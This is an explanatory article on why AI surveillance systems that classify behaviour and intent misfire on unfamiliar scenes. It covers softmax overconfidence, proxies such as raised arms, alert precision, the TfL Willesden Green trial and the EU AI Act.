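# Out-of-distribution failure in surveillance systems that classify human behaviour and intent

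## How a learned surveillance system turns camera footage into an alert

Behaviour recognition software picks out particular human actions in surveillance footage, such as a punch, a fall or a person stepping onto railway tracks. Police forces, transport operators and shops buy it because their staff cannot watch every camera at once. Most of this software now learns from example clips rather than following a hand-written description of each action. Developers run the clips through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the output is right for those clips. Out-of-distribution failure occurs when a live scene differs from the examples and the network returns a wrong answer, often with a high confidence score.

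Such systems already run in public places. *Verhaltensscanner Berlin* (2026) reports that Berlin's police switched on a system with 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square, on 28 October 2026. Hamburg's underground operator, Hochbahn, has tried another at three stations. According to TAG24's *KI-Kameras an U-Bahnsteigen?* (2026), the situations it is meant to detect include people on the tracks, people lying down, crowding and altercations.

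### From camera to operator

Ten seconds of footage from a platform camera of that kind might show a woman waiting near the edge. A man comes up quickly from behind and throws both arms around her. She turns, they embrace, and they walk off together. Any guard would take this for a greeting.

*YUTELA* (Yao, Ardabili and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that gives a good idea of how this clip would be processed. The system ran for 170 hours on 31 existing CCTV cameras at a college, a nightlife complex, a market and an arts centre. A detector first draws a box around each person in each frame. A tracker then links the boxes across frames and gives each linked series an identity number, so the man keeps the same number as he crosses the platform. Finally, a pose estimator reduces each body to a stick figure of joints, and the behaviour model works from these figures rather than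 the footage.

The skeleton doesn't include her smile, and it wouldn't include a knife either. Noghre, Pazho and Tabkhi (2025) note in *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* that poses hold up better against changes in light and background but drop detail that some tasks need, such as finding a weapon. Other systems skip the skeleton and compute features from the pixels of a short clip, which keeps details such as a knife but also keeps glare and rain.

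The behaviour model takes a short window of movement and returns a score. The shoplifting detector in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of 24 frames, which is 1.6 seconds at that store's frame rate, and starts a new one every six frames. In YUTELA, a central server then compares the scores with earlier records from the site to weed out false positives before anything reaches a user. In tests staged at each site, the mean delay before an alert ranged from 6.8 seconds for an object at the quiet college to 15.4 seconds for a behaviour at the nightlife complex, so the couple on the platform would be walking away by the time a guard looked.

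Each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it. When two people embrace, each hides part of the other, so the detector may return one box for both, or the pose estimator may attach one person's forearm to the other's shoulder. Yao and colleagues warn that such errors can affect every later stage. An auditor who tests the behaviour model only on accurate skeletons will not find these errors.

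Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system sends an alert. According to the shoplifting study, pose-based anomaly detectors produce uncalibrated scores rather than probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of theft. Someone has to compare the scores with known cases before they can be interpreted.

The system sends its alert to a person. Hochbahn's control centre checks every alert, and human monitors in Berlin decide whether officers go out. How much staff rely on the alerts varies. In netzpolitik.org's interview *„Die Polizei wird zum Datenlieferanten“* (2026), the social scientist Philipp Knopp describes two modes. In "black screen" mode, staff look only when the software presents a scene, so nobody is watching an event that the software misses. In assistant mode, the software runs in the background while staff monitor the footage as usual.

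### Four designs and what each keeps from its examples

The simplest design applies geometric rules to the output of a learned person detector. An installer draws a line along the platform edge, from A to B. If P is the point where a tracked person's feet touch the ground, the sign of (Bx − Ax)(Py − Ay) − (By − Ay)(Px − Ax) shows which side of the line the person is on. The system registers a crossing when the sign changes and the person's path passes between A and B. It sends a loitering alert when one identity number has stayed inside a drawn zone for a set time, such as five minutes. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, listed eight events as detectable at the 2024 Olympic Games. Several of them suit this method, including entry into a prohibited area and movement against the common direction of traffic.

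Only the detector here is trained on examples, and it learns what people look like. The system has no training examples of loitering. Its weak point is tracking. *GateTrace* (2026) studies where line crossings are missed when people in a crowd block one another from view. Besides testing whether someone crossed a line, its rules group events from the same track and direction, and check which regions the person occupied before and after. A loitering timer has a similar problem because it restarts whenever the tracker loses someone behind a pillar and assigns them a new ID number.

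To build a closed-set action classifier, developers fix a list of behaviours, collect clips of each, and train a network to distinguish them. At run time, the network uses a formula called softmax to divide its confidence among the listed behaviours, in shares that add up to one. netzpolitik.org's *„Eine reale Gefahr“* (2026) lists the behaviours that trigger an alarm in the Mannheim police system as blows, kicks, shoves and defensive postures; Hamburg's police add lying down. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Computers recognise certain behavioural patterns*, the developer's own page on Mannheim, says that the software raises an alert and officers then look and decide, as in Berlin.

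What such a network learns depends on who performed in its training clips. *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) reports that Mannheim's police staged 2,000 fights for the camera and expect to need 8,000 more, while Berlin's supplier relied largely on AI-generated video. The network has to assign an embrace to one of the categories on its list. *Can surveillance cameras detect violence?* (Breaking Latest News, 2023) quotes an older account by Josephine Lulamae for AlgorithmWatch, in which a Fraunhofer researcher said that the Mannheim algorithms were flagging hugs as "strangling". That was an earlier version, and the current software may no longer do this. But the vendor Irisity still describes its violence detector as reacting to raised arms, threatening stances and quick movements, and the couple embracing on the platform show at least two of these.

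Developers usually train an anomaly detector on normal footage only, without giving it a list of offences. The network learns to rebuild its input, or to predict the next moment from the last few, and the size of its error is the anomaly score, which is large when a movement resembles nothing in the training footage. Other detectors estimate how probable a movement is among normal ones, or store examples of normal activity for comparison. *ComplexVAD* (2025) uses stored examples, comparing pairs of objects in the scene with stored pairs by location, class, trajectory, size and pose. For one test pair, the pose distances were 0.03 and 0, the trajectory distances were 0.57 and 0.71, and the overall score was 0.71, so an unusual path alone was enough to produce that score. These distances make the reason for an alarm unusually easy to inspect, but they don't settle what should count as anomalous.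 In one of the project's videos, a person loiters on a pavement with a football until a skateboarder runs into the ball. The annotators marked only the collision, but the method also flagged the person and the ball standing still, and *ComplexVAD* acknowledges that the right label is ambiguous.

Some anomaly detectors learn instead from weakly labelled video, in which annotators mark a whole recording as normal or abnormal without marking when the abnormal event occurs. Multiple-instance learning treats each recording as a bag of short segments and assumes that an abnormal recording contains at least one abnormal segment. Training pushes the highest-scoring segments of abnormal recordings above those of normal ones. This saves a great deal of annotation, but Noghre and colleagues note that training tends to focus on the most prominent segment and overlook subtle events.

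The newest of the four designs uses written descriptions instead of example clips. A vision-language model, trained beforehand on large numbers of pictures with text, rates how well a frame matches a description such as "two people fighting". In *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026), a pose detector finds the people and CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, scores the scene against written prompts, without any labelled anomalies. The paper reports stable real-time operation on live CCTV at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, which is a finding about speed and uptime. A model like this stores general associations between pictures and words, but no information about the platform unless someone adds it.

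### When the scene leaves the examples

The training distribution is the range of scenes, cameras, people and behaviours that the training examples came from. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that falls outside this range. For example, footage from a ceiling-mounted fisheye camera is OOD for a network trained on footage from wall-mounted cameras.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines a test scene as in distribution when the joint probability P(X, Y) of the input X and the correct label Y is the same as in training. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, so the images look different but the correct label for each image stays the same. For example, a fight on a platform is still a fight at night, in rain, under a failing lamp. Under semantic shift, the live scene shows something that none of the training labels describes.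 If the classes are walking, standing, fighting and falling, none is right for a passer-by giving chest compressions to a collapsed man, and the closest class by movement may well be fighting.

Textbook definitions of semantic shift differ slightly. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), whereas Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, define it as a change in P(Y), typically because new categories appear. Under either definition, the practical test for surveillance is whether the behaviour belongs to any class the system has. Li and colleagues also describe a case between the two kinds of shift, in which a familiar class appears in an unfamiliar form. Their example is a car with a large bull bar. An equivalent on a platform might be a fight in which one man swings a crutch.

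An anomaly detector uses unfamiliarity as its signal for raising an alert. A knife attack raises the anomaly score, but so does a camera that a cleaner has knocked sideways, and the score alone does not distinguish between them.

The usual remedy is to retrain on local footage, which moves the training distribution closer to that of the site. YUTELA keeps one model per camera and retrains it once that camera has produced about a million frames with usable poses, which happened 101 times during the trial. Each model is retrained only on footage that its existing version has rated normal, so a fight that the model missed can be used as an example of normal behaviour in the next round. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they did not measure whether retraining improved detection.

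### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose the platform operator runs a fight detector over 10,000 clips, of which 20 contain a real fight, and tries two thresholds. The counts are invented.

| Threshold | Fights alerted | Fights missed | False alarms | Other clips left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 9,916 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9,970 |

Recall is the share of real events that raise an alert. At the lower threshold, it is 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 16 of 80, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless clips that raise an alert, here 64 of 9,980, or about 0.6%. At the higher threshold, recall falls to 50%, precision rises to 50% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%. Each row is an operating point, meaning a threshold together with the recall and false-alarm rate it produces. Because the base rate is only 20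 fights in 10,000 clips, four in five alerts at the lower threshold are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

People mix these measures up, sometimes in contracts. Berlin's tender allowed an error rate of up to 25%. In *„Eine reale Gefahr“*, Davy Wang, a lawyer at the German civil-liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, reads that as one alarm in four being false, which would be a precision of 75%. If the figure instead meant the false-alarm rate as defined here, it would permit 2,495 false alarms in the table above. *Event Detection in Videos* (2026) stresses that what counts as an event must be defined before anyone computes a rate. If the event is a person entering the view, someone who steps out and comes back counts twice. A buyer should also decide in advance whether three alerts for one brawl count as three successes or one.

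Research papers more often report ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would give 0.5. ROC-AUC doesn't require a threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but of little use for predicting a guard's workload. The anomaly model inside YUTELA has a published ROC-AUC of 0.649 on a benchmark of human behaviour, which means it scores the negative case higher in about one pair in three.

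On the same measure, one model in the shoplifting study scored 0.881 on thefts that researchers had acted out and 0.614 on real ones. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in cameras, layout and shopper behaviour. But the staged thefts took place in the same store as the real ones, so the acting may account for part of the gap, and 53 real incidents from two years of recordings are too few to separate the causes. Whatever the cause, a buyer shown only the first figure would have expected the model to perform better on real thefts than it did.

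Anyone who builds, buys or audits such a system has three questions to answer before relying on its scores. The first is whether the behaviour or intent it is meant to detect is visible in the camera's footage and still detectable in the pose estimator's output. An embrace and a chokehold, for example, may differ only in what the two people intend, which joint positions don't record. The second is whether the training examples cover the conditions where the system will be used, including the lighting, winter coats and Saturday-night crowds. The third is whether the system will indicate when they don't, or send the operator the same alert, with the same score, as it would for a real fight.

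## Deciding what to recognise: an action, a proxy or an intention

Camera footage can show a person putting an object in a pocket, but not who owns the object or whether the person means to pay. A shop that buys software to "detect theft" wants to know both. Before a developer collects example clips, someone has to decide what the software will look for, and how far that is from what the shop wants to know.

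The possible targets fall into four levels. The lowest is a position, such as a person standing beyond the yellow line. The next is an object, such as an e-scooter, followed by an action, such as raising both arms. The highest is an intention, meaning what a person is trying to bring about.

Each level adds requirements to those of the levels below it. To check a position, software needs a person detector and a line on the floor plan. To recognise an object, it also needs enough detail to rule out lookalikes. To recognise an action, it also has to follow the same person for several seconds, and the developer has to define where one action stops and the next starts. To infer an intention, it needs all of that plus facts that may never appear in the footage. Until he put his arms around her, the man in the previous section's platform clip could equally have been about to snatch the woman's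 bag. A buyer should therefore expect reliability to fall at each higher level, although a poor camera or a badly defined category can make a lower level unreliable too.

Software cannot observe an intention, so developers choose a visible sign, called a proxy, for it to detect instead. A proxy works less well the more often people do the same thing for other reasons, and training the network for longer doesn't change how often they do.

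### Pocketing as a proxy for theft

The French news agency AFP (2026) visited three shops that use behaviour analysis against shoplifters. In a supermarket in Montreuil, outside Paris, the manager received a phone alert reading "dissimulation", or concealment, because a customer had slipped a cheese into his pocket. The software flags gestures such as pocketing goods or putting them in a bag, and sends a short clip to the shopkeeper, who decides whether to step in. Veesion, a start-up that sells this kind of software, has equipped 2,000 to 3,000 French shops, although CNIL holds that shops may not use such cameras without a specific law. In February 2026 Paul Midy, a member of parliament, was proposing such a law, with a trial period until 2027.

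Latifa Gharbi, who runs a pharmacy in Paris, told AFP that her system keeps making mistakes, such as confusing a customer's phone with a theft. Putting away a phone involves much the same arm movement as pocketing a cheese. Stick figures show neither object, so only a model that works from pixels could tell them apart, and only if the hand doesn't cover the object. But even a perfect object detector would raise an alert for a customer who pockets a cheese because her hands are full and then pays for it at the till.

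Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the software sends 100 alerts in a month, and 90 of them show someone really putting goods into a pocket. Of those 90 people, nine leave without paying. Precision is then 90% for pocketing but only 9% for theft:

precision for theft = precision for pocketing × share of detected pocketings that are thefts = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

A detector that never mistook a shopper's phone for merchandise would raise precision to 10% at most, unless it also used some other sign that separates thieves from paying customers. The proxy also limits recall. A pocketing detector, however accurate, misses a thief who wheels a full trolley out through the entrance.

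A system whose alerts have low precision can still be worth buying if a person checks each clip and the checking takes little effort. The Montreuil manager pays €250 a month and says that his losses, almost €60,000 in the first year, have halved. Gharbi pays €200 a month and estimates that she saves €4,000 a year. These are their own estimates, with no similar shop for comparison, and neither says how many honest customers were stopped.

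The link between a proxy and an intention also varies from place to place. In a supermarket with hand-held scanners, customers bag their goods as they go because the shop asks them to. The footage may look just like the training footage, but the correct label for bagging an item is different. In the notation of the previous section, P(Y|X) has changed while P(X) has not, so a check for unfamiliar images would not detect the change.

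### The Willesden Green trial

Transport for London (TfL) tried to recognise actions, proxies and intentions at one Underground station, Willesden Green, from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. It later released its *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, along with slides and a data-protection assessment, in response to freedom-of-information requests. The software ran on the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. TfL listed 77 possible uses and chose 11 groups of them. Staff then spent many days acting out the behaviours to give the models examples and to test them.

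The system generated over 44,000 alerts. It sent over 19,000 to station supervisors in real time, on a screen and an iPad, and recorded about 25,000 only for analysis. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* (2024) gives an average of more than 125 alerts a day, but supervisors received about 55 a day. The counts below include the rehearsals.

| What TfL wanted to find | What the software detected | Alerts |
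|---|---|---|
| People at risk near the track | Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| People at risk near the track | Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | The same objects | 644 |
| Aggression | Raised arms | 66 |
| Weapons | A visible gun or blade | 6 |
| Fare evasion | Following someone through a gate, or jumping, crawling or pushing through | over 26,000 |

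TfL wanted to detect aggression directly but lacked the training data, so it detected raised arms instead, which it called common behaviour linked to aggression. O'Malley's *Test tube*, a journalist's account of the trial, gives the example of someone raising their hands in surrender, so the proxy can flag the victim as readily as the attacker. O'Malley also reports false positives from people who had simply put their arms in the air, but judges the method "good enough". The trial gives little support for that judgement, because TfL recorded no reports of workplace violence at the station during the year, and the 66 alerts therefore cannot show whether the method would have detected an attack on staff. It could also miss a low punch or a kick, which need not involve raised arms.

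TfL also found a more sensible use for the same gesture. A member of staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to send the supervisor an alert. Staff and supervisors had agreed in advance what the gesture meant, so the software only had to recognise an action.

Fare evasion detection failed in a different way. The software correctly detected people following one another through a gate on one ticket, but many of them were children with a parent, and alerts rose sharply at school travelling times. The movement was the same, but its meaning depended on who was following whom and at what time of day. TfL marked these alerts as invalid and set the model to ignore anyone shorter than the gate, which made height a proxy for age. A short adult who evaded the fare would now go undetected, and a tall child could still raise an alert.

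Targets lower on the ladder caused trouble too. TfL switched off the bicycle and scooter alerts after several months because the models could not separate "an unfolded bike and normal bike", or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. Even an accurate detector can waste people's time if the event it detects is usually harmless. The litter detector found newspapers and paper cups so reliably that staff grew frustrated and TfL disabled it. At the platform-end gates, the software correctly reported a person each time a driver walked through after emptying a terminating train, and TfL had to drop one of the gates. Supervisors still found the alerts about unauthorised access extremely useful overall.

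To test weapon detection, a trained firearms officer from the British Transport Police held up a machete and a handgun in several parts of the station outside opening hours. TfL was pleased with the results, given the image quality. It also says that no weapon alerts or incidents occurred in normal service, so the six alerts in the table presumably came from these tests. They show that the cameras could detect a weapon displayed in a nearly empty station. They are little evidence of whether the cameras would detect a knife held low in a rush-hour crowd, or of how often they would misclassify an umbrella as a gun, a kind of mistake that gun detectors in schools have made.

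According to TfL's slides, staff acknowledged over 60% of alerts and recorded only 1% as "Invalid". This 1% does not establish the error rate, because use of the dashboard was voluntary. Some supervisors chose not to use it, others had forgotten their login details, and acknowledgements declined towards the end. When nobody responded within an hour, the system acknowledged the alert automatically. If staff reviewed 60% of the 19,000 alerts, they looked at about 11,400 and marked 1% of those, or 114, as invalid. Nobody judged the other 7,600, so the true share of invalid alerts could be anywhere from 0.6% to about 41%.

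The dashboard's buttons also limit what the 1% figure shows. Staff could choose "Valid (Action Required)", "Valid (No Action Required)" or "Invalid", and the last applied only when the software had misdetected the behaviour as TfL had defined it. An alert for raised arms would count as valid even if the passenger was only stretching. The 1% therefore concerns the detection of actions and objects, and doesn't measure how often an alert pointed to aggression or any other intention. It is also hard to reconcile with TfL's remark that the bicycle and scooter models produced high numbers of false alerts. If even a third of those 644 alerts were false, they would exceed 1% of all alerts sent to supervisors. Staff probably left many of the false alerts unmarked, or marked them valid with no action. A count of invalid alerts also excludes the events that the software missed.

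TfL has since concentrated on simpler recognition tasks. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025) reports that by January 2025 TfL was "prioritising work" on platform safety and testing a system at Custom House station that detects people and objects on the rails. In French trials around the 2024 Olympics, results also depended heavily on the type of event.

### How well people read intention from behaviour

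Developers often justify intent detection by pointing to experienced guards, who are supposed to sense trouble before it starts. *What happens next* (Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) tested this by showing 100 clips of real footage from British towns to 50 professional observers and 50 people without experience. Eighteen clips stopped just before a fight or an act of vandalism. Another 18 showed scenes as similar as possible in which no crime followed, and the other 64 were neutral. Viewers gave their judgements on a six-point scale.

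In *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, Crundall and Eyre-Jackson report that CCTV operators and inexperienced students could both tell the crime clips from the neutral ones and from the close matches, relying especially on gestures and body position. Experience made no clear difference. On the crime clips and their matches, the operators were 69.5% accurate and the students 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

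Getting 70% of clips right shows real ability, but on a live camera most of the alarms would be false. If an observer classified 70% of each kind correctly in the previous section's 10,000 clips, of which 20 contain a fight, he would pick out 14 of the fights and raise 2,994 false alarms, a precision of about 0.5%. Precision might be somewhat higher in practice, because most street scenes are probably easier to dismiss than Troscianko's close matches. Later results for human observers are no better. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson describe a 2011 experiment by Grant and Williams in which 12 operators classified 55.5% of clips correctly and 12 other people 46.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

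Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that the earlier experiments had hidden the benefit of experience. Troscianko's clips froze on the last frame, which gave novices time to search the picture for clues. So they showed 30 police officers and 30 members of the public ten clips that ended just before a crime and ten that didn't. The last frame stayed on screen for half of the participants, and the screen went black for the others.

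To separate skill from suspicion, they used signal detection theory. It starts from a person's hit rate H, which is recall on the crime clips, and false-alarm rate F on the harmless ones. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion, which measures how readily someone says "crime", is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An observer with H = 80% and F = 50% has a d′ of 0.84, as does one with H = 60% and F = 28%. They are equally good at telling the clips apart, but the first labels far more of them as crimes.

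The police looked more like the first observer. They were much more likely than the public to predict a crime, whether or not one followed. There was only marginal evidence (p = 0.078) that they were also more sensitive when the screen went black. They chose the correct type of crime from four options more often, in 55.7% of cases against the public's 49.6%. The study was small, with only 20 clips, but it suggests that a network trained on footage labelled by former officers may learn their readiness to suspect crime along with whatever skill they have.

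*Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined a programme in which Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers watched airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. By 2012 the programme employed about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, and it had cost about $900 million since 2007. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies from 60 years, which found that people's accuracy at identifying deception from behaviour is the same as or slightly better than chance. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* (2013) gives the accuracy as 54%. It also quotes a 2008 study by JASON, a group that advises the US defence department, which found no scientific evidence for using signs of fear or nervousness to infer future behaviour or intent.

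A 2011 government validation study found that the officers identified more high-risk passengers than random selection did. GAO rejected the study as proof of effectiveness. The officers knew which passengers had been randomly selected, so they may have treated them differently, and airports joined the study at different times of year. The study's "high-risk" category also included outcomes such as carrying a fraudulent document, which differs from planning an attack. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the indicators were subjective. The Department of Homeland Security disputed part of GAO's analysis.

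The airport evidence concerns deception, and people lying at a checkpoint have good reason to look relaxed, whereas men about to fight outside a pub mostly don't hide their intentions. This may be why Troscianko's observers did better than people who try to detect lies, and it suggests that software is more likely to recognise an imminent fight than a concealed plan.

### What would make intent readable

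If people can predict fights from footage better than chance, the footage must contain some information about what comes next. The best argument for software that infers intent builds on this, starting with short-term goals. People who want to reach a place usually take a fairly direct route, so their movement narrows down where they are going.

Dee and Hogg (2004) made early use of this idea in *Detecting inexplicable behaviour*. Their method checks whether a path fits a simple model of someone heading for a goal, given the known goals and obstacles in the scene, rather than whether the path is statistically typical. A pedestrian who walks around a newly parked car takes an unusual path, but the car explains it, so the method can handle a change that would cause problems for a model of typical paths.

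Inverse planning gives this reasoning a mathematical form. It treats a path as the result of a plan and works backwards to the goal with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a man in a ticket hall starts 14 metres from the exit and 13 metres from a ticket machine. After walking five metres, he is 10 metres from the exit and 17 from the machine. If he is going to the exit, his route is one metre longer than the direct one. If he is going to the machine, it is nine metres longer. If the probability of a route is multiplied by e^−0.5 for each unnecessary metre, his path is e^(0.5 × 8), or about 55, times as likely if he is going to the exit as if he is going to the machine.

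The method works here because the two goals lead to different paths. Suppose instead that two men walk to the far end of a platform, one because the last carriage is usually empty and the other because he plans to climb through the gate and spray-paint a train. Up to the gate, P(path | goal) is the same for both, so the footage doesn't change the odds of either goal. Since very few passengers paint trains, the right conclusion is still that each man wants a seat. Dee and Hogg's method has a related limit, since a lost tourist's path may be harder to explain than that of a thief who walks straight from the shelf to the exit.

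Watching for longer can separate people whose first movements look alike. It can show, for example, whether the customer with the cheese in his pocket stops at the till. The University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* reports on an experiment in which, according to its lead author, Christina Howard, CCTV operators appeared to take extra viewing time to reduce ambiguity before deciding. A shop system could also wait, and send its alert only when someone passes the tills with unpaid goods. The warning would come later, which may be acceptable for shoplifting, but a system that waits for the first punch can't predict a fight.

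A network that infers intent needs training examples labelled with intent, which usually nobody recorded. Developers can label a clip by its outcome, but then a man who was about to throw a punch when a friend pulled him away becomes an example of harmless behaviour, and a shopper who forgot an item in her pocket becomes a thief. They can instead ask annotators what they think a person meant, but then the network learns to imitate the annotators' opinions, including any readiness to suspect. Dee and Hogg, in *Is it interesting*, evaluated surveillance software by comparing its judgements with people's. This is reasonable if the aim is to alert operators to what they would find interesting, but agreement between the software and annotators wouldn't show that either had correctly identified anyone's intent.

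The case for inferring intent is good where different goals produce different movements and the inference can be checked against something observed later. It is much weaker for hostile intent in general. Software trained on outcome labels could in principle outperform human observers, since it might find regularities that people overlook, but a developer who claims this should show it on new footage from another site.

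Inferring intent can be unreliable even from written messages, where people state their purpose in words. Gaggle monitors what pupils write on school accounts for signs of danger. Wilkins, in *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests*, summarises reporting by the Milwaukee Independent on its use in Lawrence, Kansas, where it flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Two thirds were non-issues, so its precision was about one third if every other alert was justified. In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged some 500 pupils over four years, and at least 72 ended up under arrest or in involuntary psychiatric care.

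Wilkins also describes an eighth-grade girl in Tennessee who answered her friends' teasing about her complexion with a crude joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent a night in jail. Wilkins doesn't name the software in her case. Her words had the form of a threat, and only the friendship and the earlier teasing made them a joke. Even a threatening sentence is a proxy for intent, because some teenagers write such sentences for fun.

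### Where the EU's AI Act draws the line

The difference between a gesture and an intention also matters in law. Article 3(39) of the EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes.

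Recital 18, which helps courts interpret the definition, excludes the mere detection of "readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements" unless a system uses them to infer an emotion. Its examples include a smile, a raised voice and movements of the hands, arms or head. On this reading, an alert labelled "arms raised" would probably fall outside the definition and one labelled "angry passenger" inside it, even if the same network produced both.

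It is harder to say whether the definition covers "intent to steal". The article includes intentions, but the recital's examples are all emotions, such as anger or shame. Whether a stick figure is biometric data is also debatable. Article 3(34) includes data about behavioural characteristics, while recital 14 refers to the EU's data-protection regulation, under which biometric data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification. Veesion's chief executive, Thibault David, told AFP that his product performs no biometric analysis. If he is right, the product falls outside this definition, but CNIL's separate objection to the mass analysis of personal data would still apply. Gaggle also falls outside the definition because it analyses text, whatever it infers about a pupil's intentions.

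### Writing the target down

A buyer can find most of these problems before signing a contract, with a sheet of paper and some local footage. The buyer can first write down the target, phrased as something that a witness or a record could later confirm. "Left the shop with unpaid goods" is better than "intended to steal" because a stock check or a till receipt can confirm it. The buyer can then write down the proxy, which is what the software detects. The vendor should describe the proxy in terms of movements and objects, and "suspicious behaviour" is too vague an answer. Finally, the buyer can list the innocent behaviours that share the proxy and the real cases that lack it.

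| Target | Proxy | Innocent behaviour with the same proxy | Real cases without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods leave the shop unpaid | Hand moves from shelf to pocket | Putting away a phone; pocketing goods and paying later | Full trolley pushed through the entrance |
| One person attacks another | Raised arms | Waving, stretching, greeting a friend | Kick, low punch, knife held at the hip |
| Adult passes the gate without paying | Two people pass on one ticket | Parent with a child | Adult shorter than the gate, if the software ignores short people |

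Station or shop staff should fill in the third column, since they know about the school run and the drivers who walk through the end gate. Somebody should then watch a sample of footage from different hours and count how many cases of raised arms belong to an assault. If none of 200 cases does, the true share is below 3/200, or 1.5%, with 95% confidence, by a statistical rule of thumb. At that site, an alert based on raised arms alone would probably be wrong about aggression at least 98 times in 100.

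With that figure the buyer can decide whether staff have time to check the alerts, should wait for a second sign, such as one from the till, or should settle for a target lower on the ladder. In each case, the alert on the operator's screen should name the proxy. A supervisor who reads "Arms raised, platform 2" knows what the software found and that it may not be a fight.

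## Why a classifier can be confident about behaviour it has never seen

A closed-set classifier divides its confidence among the behaviours on its list. An alert that reads "Fight, 93%" means that "fight" received 93% of that confidence, not that a fight is 93% likely. A couple embracing can get the same score, even if the training data contained no embraces.

### How softmax produces the percentage

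Take a classifier with three classes: walk, fight and fall. For each clip, the network first computes one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A higher logit means that the clip has more of the features that went with that class in training. Softmax then converts the logits z into confidences:

p(fight) = e^(z_fight) / (e^(z_walk) + e^(z_fight) + e^(z_fall))

The formulas for the other two classes have the same form. The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the three confidences add up to one. Here are invented logits for two clips, one of a real fight and one of a hug, which the training examples did not include.

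| Clip | Logits (walk, fight, fall) | Exponentials | Confidence in "fight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 1.0, 4.0, 0.5 | 2.72, 54.60, 1.65 | 54.60 / 58.97 = 92.6% |
| Hug | 0.2, 3.2, −0.4 | 1.22, 24.53, 0.67 | 24.53 / 26.42 = 92.8% |

The hug has a lower logit than the fight for every class, which could have served as a hint that it isn't much like any of them. Softmax discards this hint, although some OOD scores, such as energy, make use of it. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^(z_fight) shows why:

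p(fight) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_fight − z_walk) + e^−(z_fight − z_fall))

The classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between logits. In both clips, the logit for "fight" is 3.0 higher than the one for "walk". It is 3.5 higher than the one for "fall" in the fight clip and 3.6 higher in the hug clip, so the classifier is slightly more confident that the hug is a fight. If all three of the hug's logits were 10 lower, at −9.8, −6.8 and −10.4, its confidence would still be 92.8%.

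The formula also has no option for "none of these". The three confidences must add up to one, so the largest is always at least a third, even for a hug, which belongs to none of the classes and should get zero confidence in each.

Nothing in training lowers the classifier's confidence about the hug either. For each training clip, the developer's software computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the confidence in the correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For the fight above, the loss is −ln 0.926, or 0.077. The loss would reach zero only at 100% confidence, so the software can always reduce it a little by widening the gap between the "fight" logit and the others. Hugs don't affect the loss because no training clip shows one. Their logits come from weights that separate fights from walks and falls. Two bodies pressed together with moving arms may be enough to distinguish a fight, since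 people who walk usually keep apart and people who fall usually fall alone.

Adding a fourth class called "other" works for the kinds of behaviour the developer puts in it, but nobody can list everything people do on a platform. With 500 hugs among the examples, the network can learn to separate hugs from fights, provided the footage shows the difference. A busker's dance or a man struggling with a pushchair would need examples too. A detector with only two classes, "fight" and "no fight", has the same weakness, because "no fight" covers only the kinds of harmless behaviour in its examples.

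### Confidence far from the training data

In a very common family of networks, confidence eventually rises as a scene gets less like the training examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a step in a network that keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The other steps in these networks are mostly weighted sums. Together, these steps divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input.

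Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The line cannot return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many of them. So from some point on it stays in one region for good. There, the logit for class k is

z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for that class in that region and a_k is a constant. The gap between the leading class and the others now grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. The result holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights in a region, which would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network.

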